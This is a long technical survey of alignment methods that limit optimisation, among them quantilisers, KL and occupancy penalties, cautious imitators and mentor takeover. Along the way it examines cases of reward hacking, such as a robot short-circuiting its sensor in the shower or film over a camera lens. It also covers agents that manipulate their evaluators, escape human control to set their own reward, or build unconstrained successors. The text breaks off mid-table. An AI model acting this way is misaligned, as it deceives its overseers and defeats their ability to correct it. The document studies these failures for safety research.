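Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, looked for a compromise between limiting single actions and limiting entire histories. She used Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated choice. In this model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. When the agent picks an action, the probability of each possible next state is known and depends only on the current state and that action. The agent gets a reward for each state it visits.

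In Kosoy's version, each state also has a hidden penalty, which is never negative. Nobody knows which states have high penalties, but the average penalty over the states that the reference policy visits is at most 1. The penalties add up over time, with later ones usually counting for less, and a number η sets their weight against the reward. A quantilal policy is one that gets the best guaranteed result when an adversary chooses the penalties. Kosoy proved that it maximises

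mean reward − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's share of time there to the reference's)

As with a single choice, the adversary puts the whole penalty where this ratio is highest. If the agent enters a state that the reference never visits, the ratio is infinite, so there is no guarantee.

A cap on states can prevent a drift that a cap on actions would allow. For example, suppose a robot makes ten moves along a corridor, with a steep drop ten steps to its left. The reference policy goes left or right with equal probability, so it reaches the drop once in 1,024 runs. A policy that goes left 90% of the time makes no move more than 1.8 times as likely as the reference does, but it reaches the drop in 35% of runs, 357 times as often. A tenfold cap on states would keep the share of runs that reach the drop below 1%.

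Kosoy proved that there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and possibly on how much time has passed. If the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the current state is enough. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy generally has to randomise its choices. An algorithm can find one in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilising in this way isn't fundamentally harder than maximising.

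The guarantee depends on what counts as a state. If the states in the trading case record only the agent's cash and shares, none of them includes the harm. If they also include the other computer's file, the state with the hostile program gets its own cap, but there are 2^1,000,000 possible files, so an algorithm that has to list the states is useless. Kosoy also assumed that the agent knows the transition probabilities and always knows which state it is in. She hoped to extend the method to agents that learn the probabilities, and to a reference policy learned from an adviser.

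### When some states show false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also applies quantilising to states, but for agents that see false rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

The simplest version of the agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among all the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that at most a fraction f of states show false rewards, and that good states are common, so that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of states are truly worth less than δ. At least 1 − δ of the states then pass the threshold, and the chance of picking a false one is at most f/(1 − δ). The average true reward is therefore at least

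δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

The guarantee is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is false, the agent is guaranteed about 0.94. An agent that maximises observed reward could get almost nothing in the same case, because a false state may have the highest observed reward.

If many routes lead to the shower, most high-scoring policies may be different ways of standing in it, so an agent that picks one of these policies at random may well end up there. For worlds where the agent can't stay put, Everitt and colleagues therefore chose among policies that collect their rewards from separate sets of states, and gave policies with larger sets more probability. They considered this impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every possible policy before choosing.

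They tested the simple version on a small grid of squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9, and the remaining squares were worth 0.1. The table compares the average true reward of the quantilisers and ordinary Q-learning over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column shows what an agent would get by picking evenly among the goals and the false square.

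| Goal squares | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Even pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The quantilisers did much better than Q-learning, which spent nearly all its time on the false square. But their results varied a lot from run to run, and with only one goal they did worse than choosing uniformly at random. The theorem's guarantee (0.64 at δ = 0.8) doesn't apply because the grid has too few good squares.

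The bigger problem is the agent's exploration. The theorem assumes that the agent can get back from any state, so visiting each one does no lasting damage. In a world that contains something like plan E, this agent would seize the resources while it was still exploring.

### States visited or actions taken

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares penalties on actions with penalties on the agent's occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends in each state, or taking each action in that state. In one test with a simulated diabetes patient, the proxy objective put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision stayed close to it in actions, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

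Their theory assumes that the proxy has a correlation of ρ with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Measure the improvement in each as a number of standard deviations under the base policy. Then

true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)] / ρ

where chi-squared is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. We can see why by splitting the proxy into ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ² that doesn't correlate with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the remainder by at most the square root in the formula. Any further gain in the proxy has to come from the true reward.

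For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, a proxy improvement of two standard deviations guarantees a true improvement of at least one. An improvement of one standard deviation in the proxy does not guarantee any true improvement, because the formula gives a lower bound of −0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to give a general guarantee like this.

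The formula suggests a weaker penalty when the correlation between score and true value is higher. But designers have to measure that correlation, and rare disasters make it hard to measure. In the pink-car table, if each unit of hidden cost again cancels a thousandth of a pink car, the correlation is only 0.34, entirely because of plan E. The formula then prescribes a strong penalty, and the agent gets a true value of about 0.91. Designers whose test sample missed E would find an almost perfect correlation and make the penalty about 800 times too weak. The agent would then take plan E about once in a thousand runs, and on average do slightly worse than if it left the car alone.

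Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments in five settings, including the diabetes simulator. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that the motorway stayed clear. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. The researchers estimated the difference in occupancy by training a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

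| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Penalty on actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| Penalty on states, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
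| Penalty on states and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Penalty on states and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Penalties on actions prevented disaster in all four settings but hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes simulators. Penalties on states and actions together improved on it in all four. The evidence for penalising states alone is more mixed, because it did worse than penalising actions in the traffic simulator, at least under chi-squared.

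These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which designers could find only by measuring the true reward. All the penalties would therefore do somewhat worse in practice, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on occupancy also worked over a wider range of strengths.

In the fifth setting, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot against a reward model. The chatbot makes only one decision, its whole reply, so penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81. The base policy got 16.37, and a chatbot trained without a penalty got 9.16.

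### Search that stays close to human play

The experiments above trained a policy in advance. An agent can also apply the penalty while it searches for its next move, and the best-known tests of this come from board games.

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted agents that play well but still play like people. They tested this mainly in a version of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest, in which players can't send messages. All the players move at once, and cooperation depends on shared habits. An agent that learns only by playing against itself can develop habits that human players don't share.

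Their method, piKL, works like this on each turn:

1. A network trained to imitate human players proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. A second network estimates how well each combination of actions would turn out.
3. The agent repeatedly simulates the turn and keeps track of how well each of its actions has done on average against the others' simulated choices.
4. After each round, it shifts probability towards actions that have done well, minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the human-imitating network.

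If the averages converge, the result is the KL optimum from the previous section, with λ in place of β. A smaller λ therefore lets the agent move further from human play.

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitating network did, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. So a mild penalty improved the agent's play, probably because the human model provided useful information about the other players.

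In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and spends more simulations on promising moves. The search also favours moves that are likely under a given policy, and this preference works much like a KL penalty. With 50 simulations per move, the search raised a network's accuracy at predicting strong amateur chess players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. When they gave the human policy too little weight, accuracy fell to 52.4%. The bonus for likely moves shrinks as the search goes on, roughly halving with every fourfold increase in simulations, so a setting that keeps a short search close to human play won't do so for a long one.

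Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined piKL with learning from self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players vary in how closely they follow human habits, so it models them with several values of λ. Two versions of it played in 200 tournament games, each with one AI and six people, against a pool of 62 human players. They averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal share would be 14.3%, and ranked first and third among players with at least five games. An earlier agent that had learned from self-play alone averaged 13%. The margins of error were wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus beats the best human players. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all of them picked a version of Diplodocus as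 the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

This is good evidence that penalising an agent for departing from human behaviour needn't make it weak. It is much weaker evidence about hidden harm, because these games have none. Predicting the most likely human move in half of all positions doesn't show that the agent avoids the rare moves that no human would make.

The penalties were also fairly loose. Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL divergence eventually falls to at most the highest possible reward divided by λ, a limit that applies to each turn separately. If that reward is 1, the limit is 10 nats with λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats with λ = 0.001. After the opening turn, Diplodocus chose its own moves with a λ of only 0.0001.

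### Agents built on language models

Laidlaw and colleagues expected the choice between penalising actions and penalising states to matter for language models too, once developers trained them over long conversations or with tools. Some recent planning methods use a language model as the trusted policy. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language-model agents, describes a household planner that uses a language model's common sense to guide Monte Carlo tree search. The language model should keep the plans fairly ordinary when the search is short, but its influence will fade with more simulations, as the human policy's does in chess.

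*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a test for web-browsing agents in changing environments, includes a mathematical analysis of agents that pay a KL penalty at every step for departing from a reference policy. The reference can come from a language model, human knowledge or previously learned workflows. The analysis assumes that the reference gives every available action at least some minimum probability. This keeps the penalty finite, but it is a drawback for safety because the reference can't rule anything out. If the minimum is 1%, an agent that always takes the least likely action uses 4.6 nats per step, or 92 nats over a twenty-step task. To stay within ten nats for the whole task, it would have to average at most half a nat per step.

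## Whether the reference distribution can be trusted

All the limits on hidden cost so far depend on how good the reference distribution is. If the pink-car reference gave all five plans the same probability, a 0.1-quantiliser would choose plan E every time, and an agent that imitated the reference would choose it one time in five. As the reference, designers could use a uniform distribution over plans or programs, records of what people have done, a model that imitates people, or a language model with a suitable prompt.

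### Giving every plan the same probability

A uniform reference is easy to define, but hardly any of its plans do anything useful. If a humanoid robot has to make coffee, nearly all random motor commands leave it twitching on the floor. A quantiliser would need a tiny q to make any coffee, and the limit on its hidden cost, 1/q times the reference's, would then be enormous. A KL penalty doesn't help either. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a study of learning from demonstrations, notes that a KL penalty with a uniform reference is the same, apart from a constant, as a bonus for acting unpredictably.

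One argument against quantilisers starts from a reference like this. It claims that a quantiliser over all strategies is in effect a maximiser that can output only a limited number of bits. Suppose the reference picks strategies by running random programs, so that a strategy that takes n bits to specify has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The argument then has two halves:

1. The best n-bit strategy has a reference probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantiliser with q = 2⁻ⁿ draws only strategies that score at least as well.
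2. In a long list of strategies drawn from the reference, one of the first few times 2ⁿ entries almost certainly belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ. A maximiser can give that entry's position in about n bits, so with about n bits of output it does at least as well as the quantiliser.

MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and was generally not satisfied with the idea. If quantilising amounts to restricting output, it seems to fail too.

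The conclusion depends on the reference distribution, though. Suppose people steer the coffee robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. If the reference is an accurate model of these people, a 0.25-quantiliser draws only successful attempts. This agent is also roughly equivalent to a maximiser with two bits of output, but that maximiser only chooses among four humanlike attempts. If the reference is random programs instead, the equivalent maximiser needs enough bits to describe a whole coffee-making strategy, and that may be enough to describe something dangerous.

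The argument also ignores a constant number of extra bits. That is reasonable when comparing two agents' scores, but each extra bit doubles the limit on hidden cost, so twenty extra bits multiply it by about a million.

### Records and models of human behaviour

The main reason for using human actions is that people usually avoid the harms they forget to mention. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may leave some possible failures out of the score, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes.

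If designers draw on recorded actions directly, they don't have to trust a model. A thousand recorded paint jobs would almost certainly not include plan E, so a quantiliser that drew only from the records couldn't choose it. But the records cover only situations that people have already faced, and repeating arm movements recorded in one garage may knock over a ladder in another. The records also limit how far the agent can optimise, since the top 0.1% of a thousand records is a single record. Designers therefore usually train a model to predict what people would do in the situation at hand.

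A very accurate model may leave the quantiliser little to choose from. If the model assigns 99% probability to one action, a 0.1-quantiliser takes that action at least 90% of the time. Its other choices come from the remaining 1%, which may reflect the model's errors more than anything people do. One remedy is to have the model predict what the person would have done in slightly different circumstances, such as if the options had come in a different order or the room had been a little warmer. This sometimes goes wrong, for example if the room is made warmer when the decision is whether to wear a jacket, but it seems workable if designers choose the variations separately for each kind of task.

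A model may also be unable to do what people do. In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor considers a family of penalties that runs from KL to the quantiliser's cap, with Sudoku as an example. A person and an AI can both solve the puzzle, but the AI can't solve it the way the person does, so when it tries to imitate the person, it usually fills in the grid wrongly. A quantiliser then rarely gets it right either, unless q is very small. A softer penalty allows more correct grids, but gives little assurance that the AI has solved them as a person would.

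### Drawing from a language model

A contributor to *Explained simply*, a LessWrong discussion of quantilisers, suggests using a language model that has not undergone reinforcement learning as the reference distribution, if designers trust its predictions of safe behaviour. Adam Jermyn examines this idea in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Designers could train a model on human writing, then give it a prompt in which a good person who wants to accomplish the task describes how to do it. One problem is that the model might write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good.

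Jermyn argues that quantilising such a model makes it more powerful only to the extent that it makes it more dangerous. An agent that takes a single sample is about as capable as an ordinary good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If the prompt asks for an extremely capable person, the model might write as a brilliant biologist, whose inventions could make engineered pandemics more likely. If the agent takes many samples and keeps the best, it might get the same biologist at her best, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

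Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model writes as an exceptional biologist once in a hundred samples and as a deceptive AI once in 100,000, and that the AI's proposals score highest. At q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks the AI's proposals 0.1% of the time and the biologist's the rest of the time. At q = 0.001, it picks the AI's 1% of the time, and at q = 0.00001 it always does. Lowering q therefore does increase both power and danger at first, but not at the same rate. Most of the benefit comes by q = 0.01, and below that the agent mainly becomes more dangerous. Nobody knows how often a real model would write as a deceptive AI, so nobody knows how low q can safely go.

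The prompt adds optimisation pressure that q doesn't measure. If asking for an exceptional person restricts the model to the 1% of its writing that fits the description, any particular output can become up to a hundred times as likely. Adding a 0.1-quantiliser can make it up to a thousand times as likely as it was before the prompt.

Jermyn also doubts that quantilising is worth the computation, since a thousand samples provide only about ten bits of optimisation. Developers might do better to train a larger model for longer. A reader suggested training a second model on the selected outputs so that developers wouldn't have to repeat this computation.

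The same reader replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than agents that search directly, and don't have to be safer than the models they draw from. This answers part of Jermyn's case well, because designers who need more than ordinary human performance will have to optimise somehow. The reply doesn't help if the model's distribution is unsafe, which the reader considered the more important problem.

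Another reader proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that the standard for fairly good biology gradually rises. Jermyn thought this was somewhat better than asking for a superhuman biologist straight away, but that there could still be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model. The selection also compounds, so if the model learned only from the best tenth of its outputs each time, six rounds would take it to the top millionth of its original distribution.

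### When ordinary actions have large consequences

The next worry applies even to a perfect record of human behaviour. Taylor pointed out that most ordinary actions may turn out very good or very bad because small changes have large effects later. Posting a letter today instead of tomorrow slightly changes the traffic, which may eventually change who meets whom. People can't tell which of these effects will be good, but a superintelligent predictor might be able to.

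This matters because hidden cost depends on the predictor's information. Taylor defines a plan's hidden cost as how much worse its expected result is than that of doing nothing, or zero if it is no worse. Suppose half of all ordinary ways to paint a car lead to a distant harm of 1,000, and the other half to a distant benefit of 1,000. If the predictor can't distinguish the two halves, every way of painting has a hidden cost of zero. If it can, the average hidden cost is 500, because the benefits don't offset the harms. Even a 0.5-quantiliser could then have an expected hidden cost of 1,000, if it always drew from the harmful half.

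If the score has nothing to do with the distant effects, their harms and benefits should still cancel out on average. They might not if the agent can foresee the effects and they influence the score. For instance, a plan might score well because it sets off a chain of events that leaves nobody nearby to scratch the car. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice. It seems minor for an agent that can't predict such chains, but the same human reference may become less safe as the agent gets better at prediction.

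### Close to the imitator but not to the person

Cohen and colleagues, who trained the silent teacher described earlier, also give a theoretical argument against trusting an imitator. It begins with two coins, where heads means taking a particular action. The first coin represents a person who never takes the action, so it never lands heads. The second represents an imitator that isn't completely sure of this, and it lands heads 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so by this measure the imitator looks excellent.

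If an agent copies the imitator exactly, its KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the person never does. A quantiliser has the same problem. With q = 0.01, it could take that action half the time and still stay within its hundredfold limit relative to the imitator.

This happens because KL divergence is asymmetric. Training heavily penalises an imitator for giving a low probability to something people do, but barely penalises it for giving a small chance to something they never do. Designers can't easily check the divergence in the other direction either. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations are enough to calculate the divergence from the expert to the agent, but that calculating it from the agent to the expert requires knowing the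 expert's own probabilities.

### What an honest imitator can't rule out

A better imitator would give the forbidden action a lower probability, but Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data doesn't solve the problem for an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This is a mathematical model of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. As the imitator observes people, it shifts weight to the programs that predict their actions well. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

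The theorem concerns an unprecedented event, meaning some condition on the agent's history that has never been true before. Consider an imitator that has watched people paint cars up to the end of 2029, and take the first order of 2030 as the event. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture, such as one that predicts human painters very well.
2. Construct a twin that makes the same predictions until the event, and afterwards predicts that the painter will do whatever scores nearly as high as possible.
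3. The twin is longer by at most Δ bits. These describe the score, the event and how high a score to aim for, plus a small constant amount of code. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original program's weight.
4. Until 2030, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
5. The same is true of every program in the mixture, so the twins together have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
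6. After the event, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The KL divergence from that policy to the imitator is at most Δ bits.

So an agent with a KL limit of Δ bits can adopt the high-scoring policy, even if no human painter would behave that way. It can also wait for the event, since copying the imitator until 2030 uses none of its allowance.

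Suppose the twins need 20 extra bits and the imitator gives their behaviour a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With a KL limit of ten nats, the agent could behave this way about three times in four. A quantiliser with the same KL would behave this way much less often, but its cap is a multiple of the imitator's probability, and the imitator gives some probability to a disaster that the people it copies would never cause.

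A program that searches for high-scoring policies would realistically need more than 20 bits. If the twins needed 500 bits, the theorem would show only that a limit of about 350 nats is too loose. But the limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, and an agent allowed 0.04 nats per token would reach 350 nats after roughly 9,000 tokens.

The amount of training data doesn't appear directly in the bound. More data can make the target score slightly longer to describe, perhaps by a few dozen bits for a very long history. It also means that more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one may be more complicated. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in someone's last month with the simplest in their second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

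The proof of that result allows the event to be extremely far in the future, so it doesn't show that an agent with a limited lifetime will meet a simple unprecedented event soon. Experience with self-driving cars is better evidence, since developers keep finding new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

The theorem also doesn't prove that the high-scoring policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent can get nearly the maximum reward only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If a high score just meant a very good paint job, the loose limit would do no harm.

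### Testing the argument on Mixtral

Real language models aren't Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the Mixtral-8x7B base model. In the experiment described earlier, their agent wrote a teacher's lines, earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and learned to stay silent. The agent decided at each token how much of its remaining KL budget to use. The researchers raised the budget from zero to a final 10 or 20 nats over the first half of the six million training steps.

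With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more reward. Like the silence, this added to the KL divergence mainly at the start, because Mixtral then predicted that single spacing would continue. With 10 nats, the KL budget was too small for the switch.

Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that small a share of real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they're right, the agent was more than ten nats from human behaviour while staying within ten nats of the imitator. This is a guess, since nobody counted silent teachers in Mixtral's training data, but it's what we'd expect from the two-coin example.

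They then doubled the length of the conversations from 256 to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the budget per token. The agent's replies were empty about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to make it behave more normally. GPT-3.5 also rated the base model's teacher as more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons and than the 10-nat agent in 71%.

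The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour and keep it there, but it doesn't test the whole theorem. The theorem's high-scoring policy is simple because it is optimal. Silence probably earned the most reward in the experiment, but that isn't why it was simple. Unlike the theorem's agent, the agent in the experiment also didn't wait for an unprecedented event.

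### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator, which Cohen designed earlier with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

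For example, suppose two models of a car owner are still plausible.

| Action | First model | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint by hand | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hire a body shop | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Seize resources | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.2 |

If the set includes the true model of the person, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent within ten nats of the imitator is then also within ten nats of the person, and it can't take an action the person would never take. By keeping more models in the set, the designers can make the probability that it always includes the true model as high as they want. But the models in a larger set disagree more, which leads to more requests for help.

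In the 2030 example, both the ordinary model of a painter and its twin might be in the set. Their predictions differ completely once the first order of 2030 arrives, so the imitator asks for help. When the person paints the car in the usual way, the twin loses its weight. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

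The requests become rarer over time, and the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time. That still allows many requests. If the probability at step t were t^−0.4, the agent would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

A greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version. Designers could use disagreements among several trained models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

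Readers of a LessWrong post about the paper by Cohen and colleagues also objected that the approach works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One reader replied that if designers can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend normal behaviour to it as well. Another disagreed, because people can easily recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if no person would take the steps leading to it. The second reader seems right about tasks whose results are easy to check, but a score that rewards only the result also leaves out hidden costs. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits performance, and hope for "decently-superhuman" results without catastrophes.

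### Handing control to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the penalty and lets the agent maximise most of the time, but one or more trusted mentors can take over. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is large. Once it has consistently received high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. Whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them.

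This design uses the problem in the earlier theorem as a safeguard. An open-minded agent can't rule out that a simple unprecedented event will lead to a reward of −L forever, so its predicted value drops and a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a program of K bits can recognise some kind of event, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for a fixed constant C, the maximising part of the agent never causes that event before a mentor has done so. They also prove that the expected number of these safety takeovers is finite, and that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time.

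Covering more complex disasters weakens the performance guarantee, because L has to double for every extra bit in a disaster's description, and the bound on how much worse the agent does than its mentor grows with the square of L. An L of 1,000 covers only events with K + C below ten bits, and the performance guarantee is no better than assuming the worst until after 10²⁰ steps. The random takeovers also become rarer only slowly. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 4% around step one trillion. The agent might learn much faster than the bound requires, but Ebtekar and Cohen have no experiments yet, and their agent isn't computable.

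The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't achieve something new that none of its mentors could. More adventurous mentors would help, but the guarantee depends on the mentors never causing a disaster themselves, even when they take over in a situation the agent created. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

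## Generating plans from heuristics, and limiting the search itself

People usually think of one or two plans out of habit and check whether they will do, rather than rating every possible plan. Some alignment researchers hope that an AI could plan like this, building a plan from learned habits and then checking it. The alternative is to search a large space of plans for the one scored highest by an evaluator, the part of the system that rates plans.

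Suppose the agent rates each plan by predicting how pink the car will look in a photograph the next day. Sticking pink film over the camera lens gets a perfect rating but leaves the car grey. One plan in a million includes this trick, and no honest plan gets a perfect rating. An agent that searches ten million random plans will find about ten that use the film, and will choose one of them. An agent that thinks of only three plans, out of habit, has about a three in a million chance of finding the trick, if its habits produce the trick at the same rate.

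The evaluator is equally wrong about the film in both cases. The wide search finds the error because it looks for high ratings, and overrated plans have them. The habitual planner uses the evaluator only to reject bad plans. If half the plans it generates pass the check and it takes the first that does, it uses the film twice in a million times, as a quantiliser with q = 0.5 would if the habits were its reference. Most of the safety therefore comes from the habits, and an agent that keeps generating plans until one gets a record rating is again searching for high ratings.

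*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* similarly argues that an AI system checked by another is more likely to exploit its checker if developers train it on the checker's output, and less likely if its training goal has little to do with that output.

### The case against optimising an evaluator

There is a stronger argument, which concludes that designers should never build an agent whose only aim is a high rating:

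1. The planner looks for the plan that the evaluator rates highest.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps already give 10²⁰ plans.
3. Nobody can build an evaluator that rates all of them accurately. If the evaluator is a person, some plans will contain text that confuses or manipulates her.
4. Some bad plans therefore get higher ratings than any good one.
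5. The better the planner is, the more likely it is to find them.
6. So a capable enough planner will choose a bad plan, even if the evaluator is accurate about ordinary plans.

The argument applies even when the evaluator is the agent's own calculation, such as a prediction of what a wise judge would think of the plan, rather than a device the agent can tamper with. It also applies to simple goals, because an evaluator for painting one car has exploitable errors too.

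The fourth premise needs a restriction, because an evaluator can't be fooled if it rates one particular plan, written out in full, 1 and everything else 0. But to build that evaluator, the designers must already have done the planning. The premise is much more plausible when they want a plan they couldn't have written themselves.

The proposed alternative is an agent that cares about the car. Two apprentices in a body shop might do the same work at first, though one wants to paint cars well and the other wants the foreman to rate his work highly. The second stops painting the right side of cars once he notices that the foreman only looks at the left. The first might notice this too, but it gives him no reason to paint differently.

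The first apprentice also makes errors when he rates his own plans, but he loses out when he does, because the car ends up badly painted. If he suspected that a plan only seemed good because it confused him, he would drop it. He would also have a reason not to search through millions of plans for the one that impressed him most, since he could foresee that it would probably be one he had overrated. An agent that wants only the high rating has no reason to take either precaution.

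Judging a plan is usually easier than thinking of one, so designers might hope to improve the evaluator as fast as the planner. Supporters of the argument reply that judging is no longer easier when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to fool it.

### Where the habits come from

Critics accept much of this but ask how anyone would give an agent the right aims. Developers have to reward the agent for something during training, and they can make the same mistakes then that an evaluator would make later. If they mistake a grey car photographed under pink lights for a pink one and reward the agent for it, the agent may learn to care about pink photographs rather than pink cars. It will then pursue that aim competently, even though there is no evaluator to fool.

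One reply is that the agent's aims don't have to be perfect. Someone who prefers a slightly different pink will still paint the car, whereas a single overrated plan is enough to ruin a wide search. Developers also only have to judge what the agent does in training, not every plan it might think of once it is much more capable. This is an advantage, but it helps only with small errors, and an agent that cares about photographs is far from what its designers wanted.

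An agent with good aims may also start to test the limits of its own concepts. If it runs thousands of paint shops, it has a reason to make the paint a little thinner each year. At some point it must decide whether the result still counts as a painted car, and the chance to save money pushes it towards saying yes. A careful agent would think about what people meant by "painted", but a careful evaluator might do so too, especially if it could see the planner's reasoning as well as the finished plan.

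Another objection is that considering only two or three plans is not safe in itself, because something had to select the habits that produced them. If training in effect tried a million ways of planning and kept the one with the best results, even a single plan from the trained agent reflects about 20 bits of optimisation pressure. If the results were measured badly, training partly selected for habits that exploit flaws in the measurement. The trained network may also have learned to search internally, so that what looks like one habitual suggestion was chosen from thousands of candidates. Limiting the number of suggestions doesn't limit that search.

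Hard tasks may require a wide search anyway. Even with their modest searches, people fall for frauds and strange ideologies, often because someone wants to fool them but sometimes on their own. An AI that did the intellectual work of a whole society might have to consider as many ideas as a society does, and would presumably come across as many dangerous ones. Agents that search less may also lose to competitors that search more. Supporters of heuristic planning reply that a wide search wastes effort, because the agent has to protect its evaluator against the bad plans its own search keeps finding. That seems right for open-ended tasks with a weak evaluator, but not for Go or formal proofs, where a reliable rule determines whether the result is good.

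The argument is therefore stronger as a case against wide search than as evidence that heuristic planning is safe. Designers who use learned habits move the problem from the evaluator to training, where it may be easier to solve, though nobody has shown that it is.

### Capping the search directly

Designers can also keep the search and restrict it. The table lists four ways of doing this.

| Cap | What it limits | What it leaves free |
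|---|---|---|
| Fewer candidates | How much more likely any plan becomes than the generator makes it | The generator, including any search inside it |
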